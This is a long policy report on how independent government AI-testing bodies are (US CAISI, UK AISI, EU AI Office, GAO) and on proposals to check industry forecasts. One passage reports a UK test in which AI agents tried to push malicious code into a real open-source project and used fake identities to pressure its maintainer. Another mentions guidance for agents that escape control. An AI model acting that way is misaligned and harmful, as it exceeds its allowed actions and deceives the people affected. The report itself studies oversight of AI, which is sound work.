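If other agencies had been duplicating OTA's work, as Packard argued, they should have kept producing it after OTA closed. But GAO did not publish its first technology assessment until 2002 and had published only 16 by April 2020, about one a year. Congress at first asked the National Academies, a private body of leading scientists, for more studies, but its requests soon returned to their earlier level.

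### What remained, and what it can do for AI

Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, and could revive the office by funding it. Supporters have tried in nearly every Congress since 2001. They came closest in 2019, when the House approved $6 million, but the final budget left the money out.

Congress chose to expand GAO instead. In 2019 GAO, by then called the Government Accountability Office, created a science and technology assessment team with 49 staff. The team had more than 100 by 2026, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. GAO told Duffany in September 2025 that it had published close to 40 assessments since 2019. That is about six a year, far more than before but still well below OTA's rate. GAO had also begun to publish short explainers, including a two-page one on AI agents that month.

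Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls the team "better than nothing". Its staff also work on audits, and a 2019 review for Congress reported worries that audits would crowd out the assessments. It also has no bipartisan board of legislators to defend it. In 2025 a House bill would have cut GAO's budget by about half, and the head of GAO warned that he would have to curtail its science and technology work, but the team survived.

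In its work on AI, GAO has been limited by a lack of access to information that OTA never faced to the same degree. The X-ray laser belonged to the government, and federal agencies had to answer OTA's questions. GAO has strong rights to see federal agencies' records but few to see those of private companies that are not working for the government. When it studied the environmental effects of generative AI in 2025, it reported that companies were generally not disclosing how much energy and water their models used. Without such basic information, GAO also could not test a company's forecast of what its next model would do.

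Several European parliaments have assessment offices, some modelled on OTA. Britain's dates from 1989 and Germany's from 1990. The German office published a study of ChatGPT and similar systems within about six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so such an office can be fast when it keeps expertise on hand. Its staff worked largely from published research on a product that anyone could try. This research was enough for them to explain the technology to legislators, but it did not show them what OpenAI was training next. European offices are also vulnerable to budget cuts, and Denmark's much-admired Board of Technology lost its state funding in 2011.

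Without an OTA, legislators learn a good deal about AI from company briefings and from fellows paid by outside funders. Transformer reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million on federal lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million and Meta $26 million. The $48.5 million total covers many subjects besides AI, but it is slightly more than OTA's last full budget in today's money.

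## How independent today's government AI testing bodies are

GAO can't make an AI company show it a model. Since 2023, however, several governments have set up bodies that run companies' models themselves, sometimes before the public can. They are meant to provide *independent technical capacity*, a government's ability to test technical claims with its own people, access, tools and right to publish. Six questions help to judge how much of it a body has:

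- Money: who pays, and could they cut the budget after an unwelcome finding?
- Staff: who appoints and dismisses the head, and where did the experts work before?
- Access: can the body see a model if the developer refuses?
- Computing power: can it run and train models on machines that no developer controls?
- Choice of questions: who decides what it tests?
- Right to publish: who can stop a report?

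### The American centre

The US AI Safety Institute opened in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their major models before and after release. That December, the institute and its British counterpart published a test of OpenAI's o1. The model solved 45% of 40 public hacking exercises, while the best earlier model they tested solved 35%.

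In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He could do this without Congress because no law had established the institute. He announced that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had issued only voluntary ones. After Executive Order 14434 changed the government's name for AI, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

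NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. Its tasks include checking whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and assessing how American and foreign systems compare. It is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. That job conflicts with testing, because a frank report on an American model's dangers might give foreign regulators a strong argument for regulating it.

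Congress gave the centre $10 million for the year, out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI work, according to a letter from the advocacy group ARI (2026) and other organisations that want Congress to spend more. The centre's $10 million is less than a quarter of OTA's last budget in today's money.

#### Classified tests and an unpublished framework

In May 2026 the centre announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the centre had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. Four weeks later, Executive Order 14409 gave the most sensitive work, the classified test of AI models' hacking ability, to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency. Under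 the order, as published in the Federal Register, NIST's director has only a right to be consulted.

The agencies have a good reason to keep the test itself secret, since developers could train their models on questions they had seen. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer networks, so it has its own use for models that hack well. The Air Force was in a similar position in the 1950s, when it counted Soviet bombers while asking Congress to fund its own.

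A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect, though testing inside the government would continue. The story, which Gizmodo summarises in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relied on unnamed sources. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who issued the instruction, and some of their colleagues thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios asking them to let the centre publish where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and pointed to the centre's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

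The agencies finished the voluntary access framework by its August deadline. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House would show the details only to participating companies. The June order had told agencies to design the framework with developers. But according to Semafor, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before a White House meeting on 4 August. A company that officials had not briefed would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

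People at the briefings told Axios that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". The framework leaves out open models (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026), for which testing before release matters more because a company can withdraw a closed model but can't recall copies of an open one. A voluntary American framework probably wouldn't have reached the Chinese companies that make the best open models anyway.

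#### The White House moves closer

On 8 November 2026 the Associated Press reported that a White House office had recently asked officials at the US centre for AI safety to report to it informally. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two former officials who asked not to be named. It also describes the centre's trouble keeping a leader. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and NIST's head has been acting director since. Critics of the new arrangement feared officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

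The Associated Press also wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which overstates what happened. NIST lists several releases after the reported instruction, including work on three Chinese models: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. In October the centre, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents escape control, including sharing information publicly. The newest release, from 24 November, is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on measuring *uplift*, meaning how much better people do a task with AI than without it. The centre is taking comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

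Full public reports on American models have stopped. The last one on NIST's list is the joint test from December 2024. The centre described some of its security work with OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2025, but every model it has assessed in a report of its own since Lutnick's reorganisation is Chinese. The gap in full reports on American models therefore began about a year before the reported instruction. Nobody outside the government knows how many reports, if any, the instruction stopped.

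### Freedom from firms and freedom from politicians

Officials imposed this silence, and the companies don't seem to have pushed for it. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI in the week before the reported instruction, and Congress funds the centre. The most formal objection came from a senator in the president's own party. A White House that wants American AI to look strong might suppress a critical report without any company asking it to. It might equally suppress a report that praised a company it disliked, such as Anthropic, which the Pentagon has designated a supply-chain risk.

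The White House science advisers of the 1960s were in much the same position as today's government AI testing bodies. Few of them depended on the contractors they reviewed, but Nixon could still keep their report on the supersonic airliner secret. To release it, they needed a right to publish, which rules against company funding would not have given them.

Firms could still gain influence through the same White House. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders create an organisation to set their own safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). If he does, companies would write the standards and the centre might not be consulted.

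### What voluntary access means

Developers decide whether to give American and British testers access to an unreleased model, and can decline the next time. They negotiate the terms with the government in a memorandum, which a change of government can reopen, as happened to OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements. The June order sets a maximum of 30 days of early access, so a company that offered two days would still comply. The order's benchmark covers only hacking, so a company could complete the process without anyone testing whether its model helps make biological weapons or automates AI research.

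At the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, developers promised governments early access to their models. Politico reported the following April that the British institute still could not test most of the leading models before their release. Access has improved since then, and companies sometimes give testers more access than any customer gets. When the British and American bodies assessed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, they compared it with closed American models whose safeguards had been switched off to reduce refusals, which only the developers could have arranged.

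UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of the way the model was hosted (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They estimated its overall hacking ability from one benchmark of 41 tasks, so the estimate was less certain than their estimates for other models. Limited access more often produces a vague result than a wrong one, and a company can say that a vague result is consistent with whatever it claimed.

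### Britain's institute

The UK AI Security Institute, which began as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, has about eight times the American centre's budget. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at Google DeepMind and, before that, OpenAI. The institute gets priority on the national supercomputers that the government is expanding. It also writes its own testing software, so it doesn't have to borrow the companies' tests. It gives the software away, and says that governments, companies and academics around the world use it.

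The institute has also published findings that embarrassed both itself and its suppliers. In August 2026 it disclosed that, during a routine hacking test, agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and had created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it (Dunton 2026, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*). The institute relies on both companies' goodwill for early access and was partly at fault, so it had two reasons to keep quiet. One disclosure can't show what it has held back, but it is better evidence of a right to publish than a promise would be.

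The AI Security Institute's weak point is that it belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is also responsible for the plan to expand public computing twentyfold and for attracting AI companies to Britain. If one of the institute's findings threatened an investment, the same secretary of state would be responsible for both. In July 2025 the government signed a memorandum with OpenAI that covered both sharing technical information with the institute and possible investment in data centres. No law guarantees the institute's existence or its access to models.

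### The EU's legal powers

Unlike the American and British bodies, the EU AI Office can demand access to companies' models. Under the AI Act it can request a general-purpose model's documentation and, if that is not enough, evaluate the model through its interface or source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, on companies that refuse. These powers mostly cover models that companies put on the European market, so they don't give the Office access to research that companies keep internal.

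The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, had more than 125 staff in 2025. That year it also offered contracts worth about €9 million to outside organisations that could help it evaluate models. But many of its staff work on promoting AI instead of checking it, and the office is in the same department that runs the gigafactory policy. Congress split up the US Atomic Energy Commission because it had a similar conflict between promoting an industry and regulating it.

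The AI Act tries to make up for this with a scientific panel of up to 60 outside experts, who must be independent of AI developers and may not take instructions from anyone. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a *qualified alert*, which can lead to an evaluation. The Commission chooses the panel's members and decides how to respond to its alerts. The panel is therefore well protected from companies but only partly from politicians, and it has no models or computers of its own.

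### A report without a laboratory

The International AI Safety Report reviews published research and involves no testing. About 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio, prepare it for some 30 countries and several international organisations. Governments nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers decide its content. The British government pays for the staff who support them. Editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026.

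The review has the clearest right to publish of the four, but it has access only to material that a careful reader could find. When companies publish most of the evidence on a question, the review relies mostly on their evidence, however independent its writers are.

| | US centre (CAISSI) | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office and panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
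| Money | $10 million a year from Congress | About eight times as much, from a ministry | Commission budget | British government funds the support staff |
| Staff | No permanent director | Many technical experts, some from AI companies | More than 125 (2025), plus up to 60 panel members | About 100 outside experts |
| Access to models | Voluntary; agreements with five companies in May 2026 | Voluntary | Can demand it and fine those who refuse | Published research only |
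| Computing power | None listed on its page | Priority on national supercomputers | Buys help from contractors | None |
| Choice of questions | Commerce Department's list of tasks | Its own, within security and public safety | The AI Act | The writers, within a mandate from governments |
| Right to publish | Reports on Chinese models; no full report on an American one since 2024 | Yes, including its own failure | The Commission decides | Yes |

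The British, American and European bodies also belong to a ten-member international network on AI measurement. CAISI says it participates partly to "counter authoritarian influence", so the United States has a political aim even in this shared work.

### Who tests claims about the future

Most government testing checks whether one model is dangerous now, which can't show whether an assumption about AI's trajectory is right. Testing that assumption requires running comparable tests on many models over several years and comparing the results with what forecasters expected.

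Britain has come closest to independent government testing. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated leading models since November 2023, and the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines two years of results. According to the UK government's December 2025 summary, the length of some hacking tasks that AI can finish without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months, or growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year. A minister who hears that AI will soon work unaided for weeks can use this rate to estimate when that might happen, at least in hacking. The institute chose its subjects for their bearing on security, so the rate is much less useful for judging AI's progress in offices and hospitals, where the companies' forecasts have been weakest.

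The American centre measures a different assumption, that the United States leads and by how much. It uses a method like the ratings in chess, in which every model gets a score for ability *a* and every task a score for difficulty *d*. The chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *a*)/400))

If a model solves a task half the time, a model scoring 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving it, or about a 91% chance. Testers can then measure a Chinese model's lag by looking up how much earlier the best American models reached its score.

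DeepSeek V4, which the centre tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026). In June, Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 and called it the strongest open-source model on standard coding tests. The company had a reason to promote the model, since it was planning to sell more shares and its market value had risen from $7 billion to $65 billion since its first listing. CAISI (2026) nevertheless largely confirmed the claim, finding that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. The centre judged it to be on par overall with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and on par in hacking ability with an Anthropic model from four months earlier.

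The confirmation is more convincing because it came from an American agency with a mandate to protect American dominance. The estimates of how far Chinese models lag are a little less certain. CAISI explains that its tests include FrontierScience, which OpenAI developed, and PortBench, which CAISI built and hasn't published. OpenAI's models might do unusually well on OpenAI's test, which would make Chinese models look further behind. Two models from two companies are also too few to tell whether the gap is closing.

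Kimi K3 followed in July. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so in six and seven. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is the better guide. On the 41 tasks that involved attacking a web browser's software, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. These results could inform officials who have read headlines about Chinese parity or an unassailable American lead.

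Neither body has published a direct test of compute primacy, which would require training models of many sizes, as Hoffmann and colleagues did when they corrected the first scaling laws. The American centre couldn't afford this, because a single run at the EU's threshold would cost about $14 million, more than the centre gets in a year. Smaller experiments would cost less, and Britain's institute has access to machines that could run them.

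The International AI Safety Report reviews other people's evidence about future AI progress, and its 2026 edition considered scenarios ranging from a stall to an acceleration. The AI Act makes the EU AI Office responsible for judging whether companies comply with the law, but not for examining the Commission's own prediction of a leap towards AGI.

### Non-profit evaluators

The organisations that most directly test assumptions about AI's progress are outside government. In March 2025 METR measured how long skilled people take to do tasks that AI models complete half the time. It found that the length of these tasks had doubled about every seven months for six years, and possibly faster in 2024. The later British figure of eight months for hacking is based on different tasks, so it adds separate support for METR's result.

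METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations and is funded largely by donations, including about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists. Neither a company nor a president can cut its budget, but it depends on companies for access. When METR assessed GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its report. Anthropic gave it far more freedom in 2026 but still decided which evidence the public could see.

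Epoch AI needs much less permission from AI companies. It runs its benchmarks on models that anyone can buy and estimates computing power from public records, so a company that disliked its findings could do little to prevent new ones. But it can't measure what stays inside a laboratory, including the automated research on which the case for a lasting lead depends. It is funded mostly by grants, and its largest funder has been Open Philanthropy, which relied on money from an early investor in Anthropic. It has also done paid work for AI companies, including the FrontierMath benchmark for OpenAI.

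These organisations choose their own questions, which is why they have studied the pace of AI so closely. But no official has to read their work, and they cannot make a company answer their questions. METR can publish what it likes about a released model but needs the company's consent for internal access. The American centre, by contrast, has agreements with five developers but may need the White House's consent to share its findings with anyone.

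## What a body able to check claims about AI's future would need

To check the industry's forecasts, a government would need a body, or several working together, that could get evidence from companies and publish what it found. What else the body would need depends on which assumption it is checking.

### Checking whether transformative AI is near

A government needs its own series of measurements, taken the same way on every important model for years. Suppose the length of the tasks AI can finish alone has been doubling every seven months, as METR found, and a minister wants to know whether the pace has slowed to one doubling a year. After six months, the tasks would be 1.8 times as long at the old pace and 1.4 times as long at the new one, a difference that one odd result could hide. After two years, they would be about 11 times as long or 4 times as long. A body that checks such claims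 therefore needs to start measuring well before a decision is due.

Measuring AI also gets more expensive as it improves, because the test tasks get longer and somebody has to pay skilled people to do them for comparison. Having three people attempt each of 50 eight-hour tasks at $150 an hour would cost $180,000. If each task took a month, the cost would be $3.6 million.

Tests of released models can't show whether AI is speeding up AI research, so the body would also need early access to unreleased models and to companies' internal records. Useful records include how many research tasks agents finish unaided, how often staff have to correct them and how much compute goes to experiments. METR saw some of this information at Anthropic, but the public did not. In its September report on automated research, OpenAI said that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress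 towards self-improving AI. That would help, but an outsider would still need to be able to inspect the records behind each company's tracking.

Finally, the body would need data on what AI does in ordinary workplaces. A discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, has sections on adding AI questions to federal surveys, voluntary reporting by companies of their AI use, and detailed employment forecasts for the occupations most sensitive to AI.

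### A register of forecasts

Even with good measurements, officials have to guess whose predictions to trust. A public register could help by listing each forecast with its date, the probability the forecaster gave it, the test that will settle it and the person who will judge the result. Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 had a date and a list of abilities, but no probability and no agreed test. Hassabis's claim about ten times the Industrial Revolution would have to go on a separate list of claims that nobody can score.

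A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a company gave a 90% chance to each of four events and two of them happened, it would score (2 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81) / 4 = 0.41. That is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every event a 50% chance.

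Four forecasts are far too few to judge anyone by. The register would need dozens of questions, many of which could be checked within a year. If companies chose which forecasts to file, they could file only the safe ones, so the body should set the questions, put the same ones to developers, sceptics and ministries, and record who declined to answer. None of the American bills would create such a register. The closest provision is a forecasting prize competition, which the House draft includes among its measures for workers.

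### Checking whether computing power decides

A body could test part of compute primacy by training models itself. Estimates suggest that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds a year. Researchers could train a model with the best published methods of 2024, using 10²⁴ FLOP, and then measure how much compute the published methods of 2026 need to reach the same loss. If the estimate is right, they should need about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, the 2024 run would cost about $1.4 million and the 2026 run about $160,000. If the 2026 methods needed 5 × 10²³ FLOP, algorithms would be improving much more slowly than estimated, and compute would explain more of the progress.

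The test has limits because companies don't publish their best methods, and a pattern that holds at 10²⁴ FLOP may fail at 10²⁷. Loss also doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. The body would therefore need companies to tell it confidentially how much compute they used at each stage of training each model. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to document the compute they used in training.

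The claim that compute decides which country leads is easier to check, because the body could use it to make a prediction each year. The gap in hardware implies that Chinese models should be more than a year behind American ones, but so far the lag has been shorter. If the actual lag moved towards the predicted one over several years, the assumption would look stronger. To make the prediction, the body would need regular data on who makes, owns and rents advanced chips, including Chinese companies' use of foreign cloud services. The American centre already estimates the actual lag.

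### What it would cost

Much of the body's budget would now go on AI. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. A hundred government analysts using that much for 250 days a year would need $60 million of AI. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, which would add $35 million. The total would be about $95 million, roughly two-thirds of the cost of a single training run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

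The AI part of this estimate is very unstable. In September OpenAI put the median researcher's use in mid-August at just over $600 a day, which would make the bill $15 million. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's top researchers use as much as $23,000 a day, which would make it $575 million. An official who studies employment surveys needs far less AI than somebody who runs experiments all day, and large customers rarely pay list prices. But analysts with much weaker tools than the people they are checking would struggle to keep up. The companies might offer the AI almost free, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for federal agencies in 2025, but the body would then depend on them for its tools.

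The American centre has $10 million from Congress this year, or about $15 million including half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. The $15 million would pay for 25 analysts' use of AI at OpenAI's rate, with nothing left for salaries. OTA's last budget, about $45 million in today's dollars, would cover less than half of the $95 million. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who sponsors bills on the centre, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

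IFP estimated the centre's budget from the jobs that the AI Action Plan gives it. A "limited" centre would need $26 million a year, close to the $27 million the president requested for 2027, and an "equipped" one would need $84 million. IFP allowed only 8% of staff costs and overheads for computing. That is about $6 million in the larger budget, enough for about ten analysts at OpenAI's rate. IFP made its estimate before OpenAI published the $2,400 figure, so the estimate is probably too low for a body that has to keep pace with the companies' own researchers. IFP also calculated that the US would spend $850 million a year if it gave the centre the same share of its government budget as Britain gives its institute.

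### What the proposals would secure

The bill that has moved furthest would do the least. In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously to put the centre in law with $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The $20 million is only an authorisation, which permits Congress to spend money but doesn't provide any. Obernolte proposed $100 million and then withdrew the amendment. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains that House rules capped the figure at $20 million. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a limit on how many technical experts the centre can hire.

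The Great American AI Act draft, which Obernolte wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan, is much more ambitious. It would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and authorise $100 million a year for three years. The centre could charge large developers fees, spend the money without waiting for Congress, and pay experts up to the vice president's official salary, a little under $300,000. Its duties would include tracking overall progress in AI at home and abroad, and reporting each year on dangerous abilities that models are "plausibly expected to possess" in the coming years. No other American proposal comes closer to having a government body check assumptions about AI's future.

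The draft is weaker on publication and political independence. The centre could not publish a company's information without its consent, and no government could use that information to regulate the company's activity. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term. The arrangement would expire after three years, which is barely long enough to detect a change in AI's pace. The draft also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so some of the centre's work would rely on compute primacy, one of the claims it would be checking.

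The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, would keep the centre inside NIST and give it the mission of helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices. The centre would work from information that is public or that companies volunteer. The bill would prevent a commerce secretary from abolishing the centre by announcement, but none of the functions it lists for the centre involves tracking where AI is heading.

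Two other drafts, on advice to Congress, come from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created. NSCEB wrote them with biotechnology in mind, but they would also cover AI. NSCEB's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would make GAO's technology assessment team permanent in law, give it $13.4 million a year for ten years and require it to scan for important trends. NSCEB's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) would create a congressional science adviser with a renewable five-year term. Federal agencies would have to give the adviser any information requested unless the law forbade it, so Congress might get to see the American centre's unpublished reports. The adviser would have no such right to information from companies, and the monthly briefings for members would include contributions from technology industry leaders. Either chamber could remove the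 adviser by resolution.

Restoring OTA's funding would need no new law. In May 2025, 34 representatives led by Mark Takano, a California Democrat, asked for $6 million to restart it (Duffany, 2025, *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*). At IFP's rate per person, that would pay for about 17 people. But OTA's old statute lets its board issue subpoenas, which could in principle reach a company's records. No other American proposal discussed here includes a comparable power. A bipartisan board might seldom agree to use it against a large company, and the statute still bars OTA from running laboratories.

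The European proposal, from Negele and colleagues, is for a single AGI Preparedness Report. Independent authors with "the freedom, access and resources" to finish it within months would write it, then present it to the heads of EU governments at a dedicated event. Negele and colleagues note that Europe has no leading AI developers, so its policymakers often rely on outside sources and technical claims are harder to assess. A single report would start to go out of date as soon as the next models appeared. It would be more useful if the EU AI Office updated the report's measurements every year, using its legal power to demand access.

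The sponsors did not design these plans around the six parts of independence, so the verdicts below are judgements based on the plans' proposed terms.

| Proposal | Parts it would strengthen | Parts it would leave weak |
|---|---|---|
| House Science Committee bill | Money, slightly | Staff, access, computing power |
| Great American AI Act draft | Money, staff, choice of questions | Access, right to publish |
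| Future of AI Innovation Act | Staff, slightly | Access, choice of questions |
| IFP budget | Money, staff | Access, computing power, right to publish |
| Tech FUTURES draft | Money, staff, choice of questions | Access to companies, computing power |
| Tech CONNECT draft | Staff, access to agencies' information | Money, access to companies, computing power |
| Refunded OTA | Access, choice of questions, right to publish | Money, computing power |
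| AGI Preparedness Report | Choice of questions and right to publish, once | Lasting money, computing power |

Computing power is the most neglected requirement. The most practical remedy may be a separate bill to make permanent the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing and data for researchers. The House committee advanced the bill by 29 votes to 0. The centre could run training experiments on the resource if Congress let it book time. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the Energy Department, which has its own supercomputers, according to Transformer.

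Most of this will have to start again, because bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats take over the majority that month (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Transformer reports that the draft Great American AI Act had already stalled, mainly because most Democrats thought it overrode too many state laws.

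### Objections to building one

Governments can't match what AI companies pay. IFP based its cost estimate on the top of the ordinary federal scale, $195,200 a year, and said senior researchers would need more. Still, Transformer describes the centre's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, and they include Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. Some experts will accept a lower salary for interesting work and a chance to influence policy, but they may be less willing to accept job insecurity. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job of director within days in April, and Transformer reports that this was partly because the administration disliked Anthropic.

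Companies can also withdraw access. The draft Great American AI Act would require developers to hire licensed auditors and would let the centre see their reports, but the centre's own assessments would still depend on public or volunteered information. As a customer, the government could make access for testers a condition of selling AI to the military, though critics of the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic would point out that officials could abuse that leverage. A safer precaution is to design the body so that losing access would damage only part of its work. It could still test released models, follow the supply of chips, survey employers and keep the register.

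Some of what the body learned would have to stay secret, because developers could train on its test questions and hackers could use its findings. These risks usually justify withholding details but not conclusions. The body could publish every result after a fixed delay, with a list of what it left out and why, unless a named official gave written reasons for holding it back. Congress could give the body's head the same right to publish as the head of the Energy Information Administration. If findings had to stay classified, the kind of adviser Tech CONNECT proposes could at least read them on behalf of the legislators voting on the policy.

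Official forecasters make mistakes too, as Team B did. A single official forecast could make matters worse if ministers stopped listening to dissenters, such as the Army and Navy analysts who doubted the missile gap. The body should therefore publish dissenting forecasts alongside its own and score its staff's forecasts in the same register as everyone else's.

The hardest objection to answer is that governments close or weaken bodies that contradict them. OTA closed even though its statute survived, so a law is only partial protection. When the House Appropriations Committee voted for the 2025 cut to GAO's budget, its chairman, Tom Cole, said this would curtail GAO's "self-directed, liberal initiatives". Duffany links the vote to GAO's investigations of the White House budget office. Riddle (2026), in *The U.S. relied on these science advisers*, reports that the government has dismissed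 hundreds of expert advisers since Trump returned to office. Wang (2026), in *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*, reports that the Commerce Department deleted a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy in August. Both the House and the Senate plans would keep the centre in that department.

No design can fully protect an agency from a hostile government. Multi-year funding and fees would make it harder to cut off the agency's money, and dividing the work among several bodies would make it harder to suppress. If the American centre, the British institute and an office in Congress all used compatible tests and published their data, closing one would leave a gap in the series of results but would not end it. Officials could also ignore the body. When the administration restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable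 models in 2026, the American centre seems to have tested one of them days before, but Transformer found that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the decision. Officials could be required, at almost no cost, to respond in writing to the body's findings.

### Cheaper measures

Before creating such a body, governments could require every AI strategy to name the source of each technical assumption, any financial interest that source has, the measurement that would show the assumption was wrong, and the official who would then have to act. This rule would have required the Commission to name its sources for von der Leyen's remark about human reasoning without being asked. Governments already do part of this. Britain has to review its state pension age by a fixed date, and California has to review its definition of a frontier model every year.

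An entry for the EU's gigafactories might record the claim that European developers will need tens of thousands of chips in one place, cite the Commission's own plan as the source, and name the largest training run by a European customer as the measure. It might add that the Commission will review funding for later sites if no customer has used more than 10,000 chips at once within two years of opening. These figures are invented, and officials might choose others, but they would have to do so before the contracts were signed, when it would still be easy to admit a mistake.

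Keeping the register of forecasts would also be cheap compared with testing models. Ten staff at IFP's rate would cost $3.5 million a year, and they could settle most of the questions without access to companies. Officials could also commission studies from METR or Epoch AI, or ask companies with opposing interests, such as Nvidia and Anthropic, to criticise each other's evidence on chips. These measures would do little to test claims about automated research, because they can't reveal what happens inside a laboratory. They would help most with slower-moving questions about adoption, productivity and demand for computing, on which governments are spending most of the public money.
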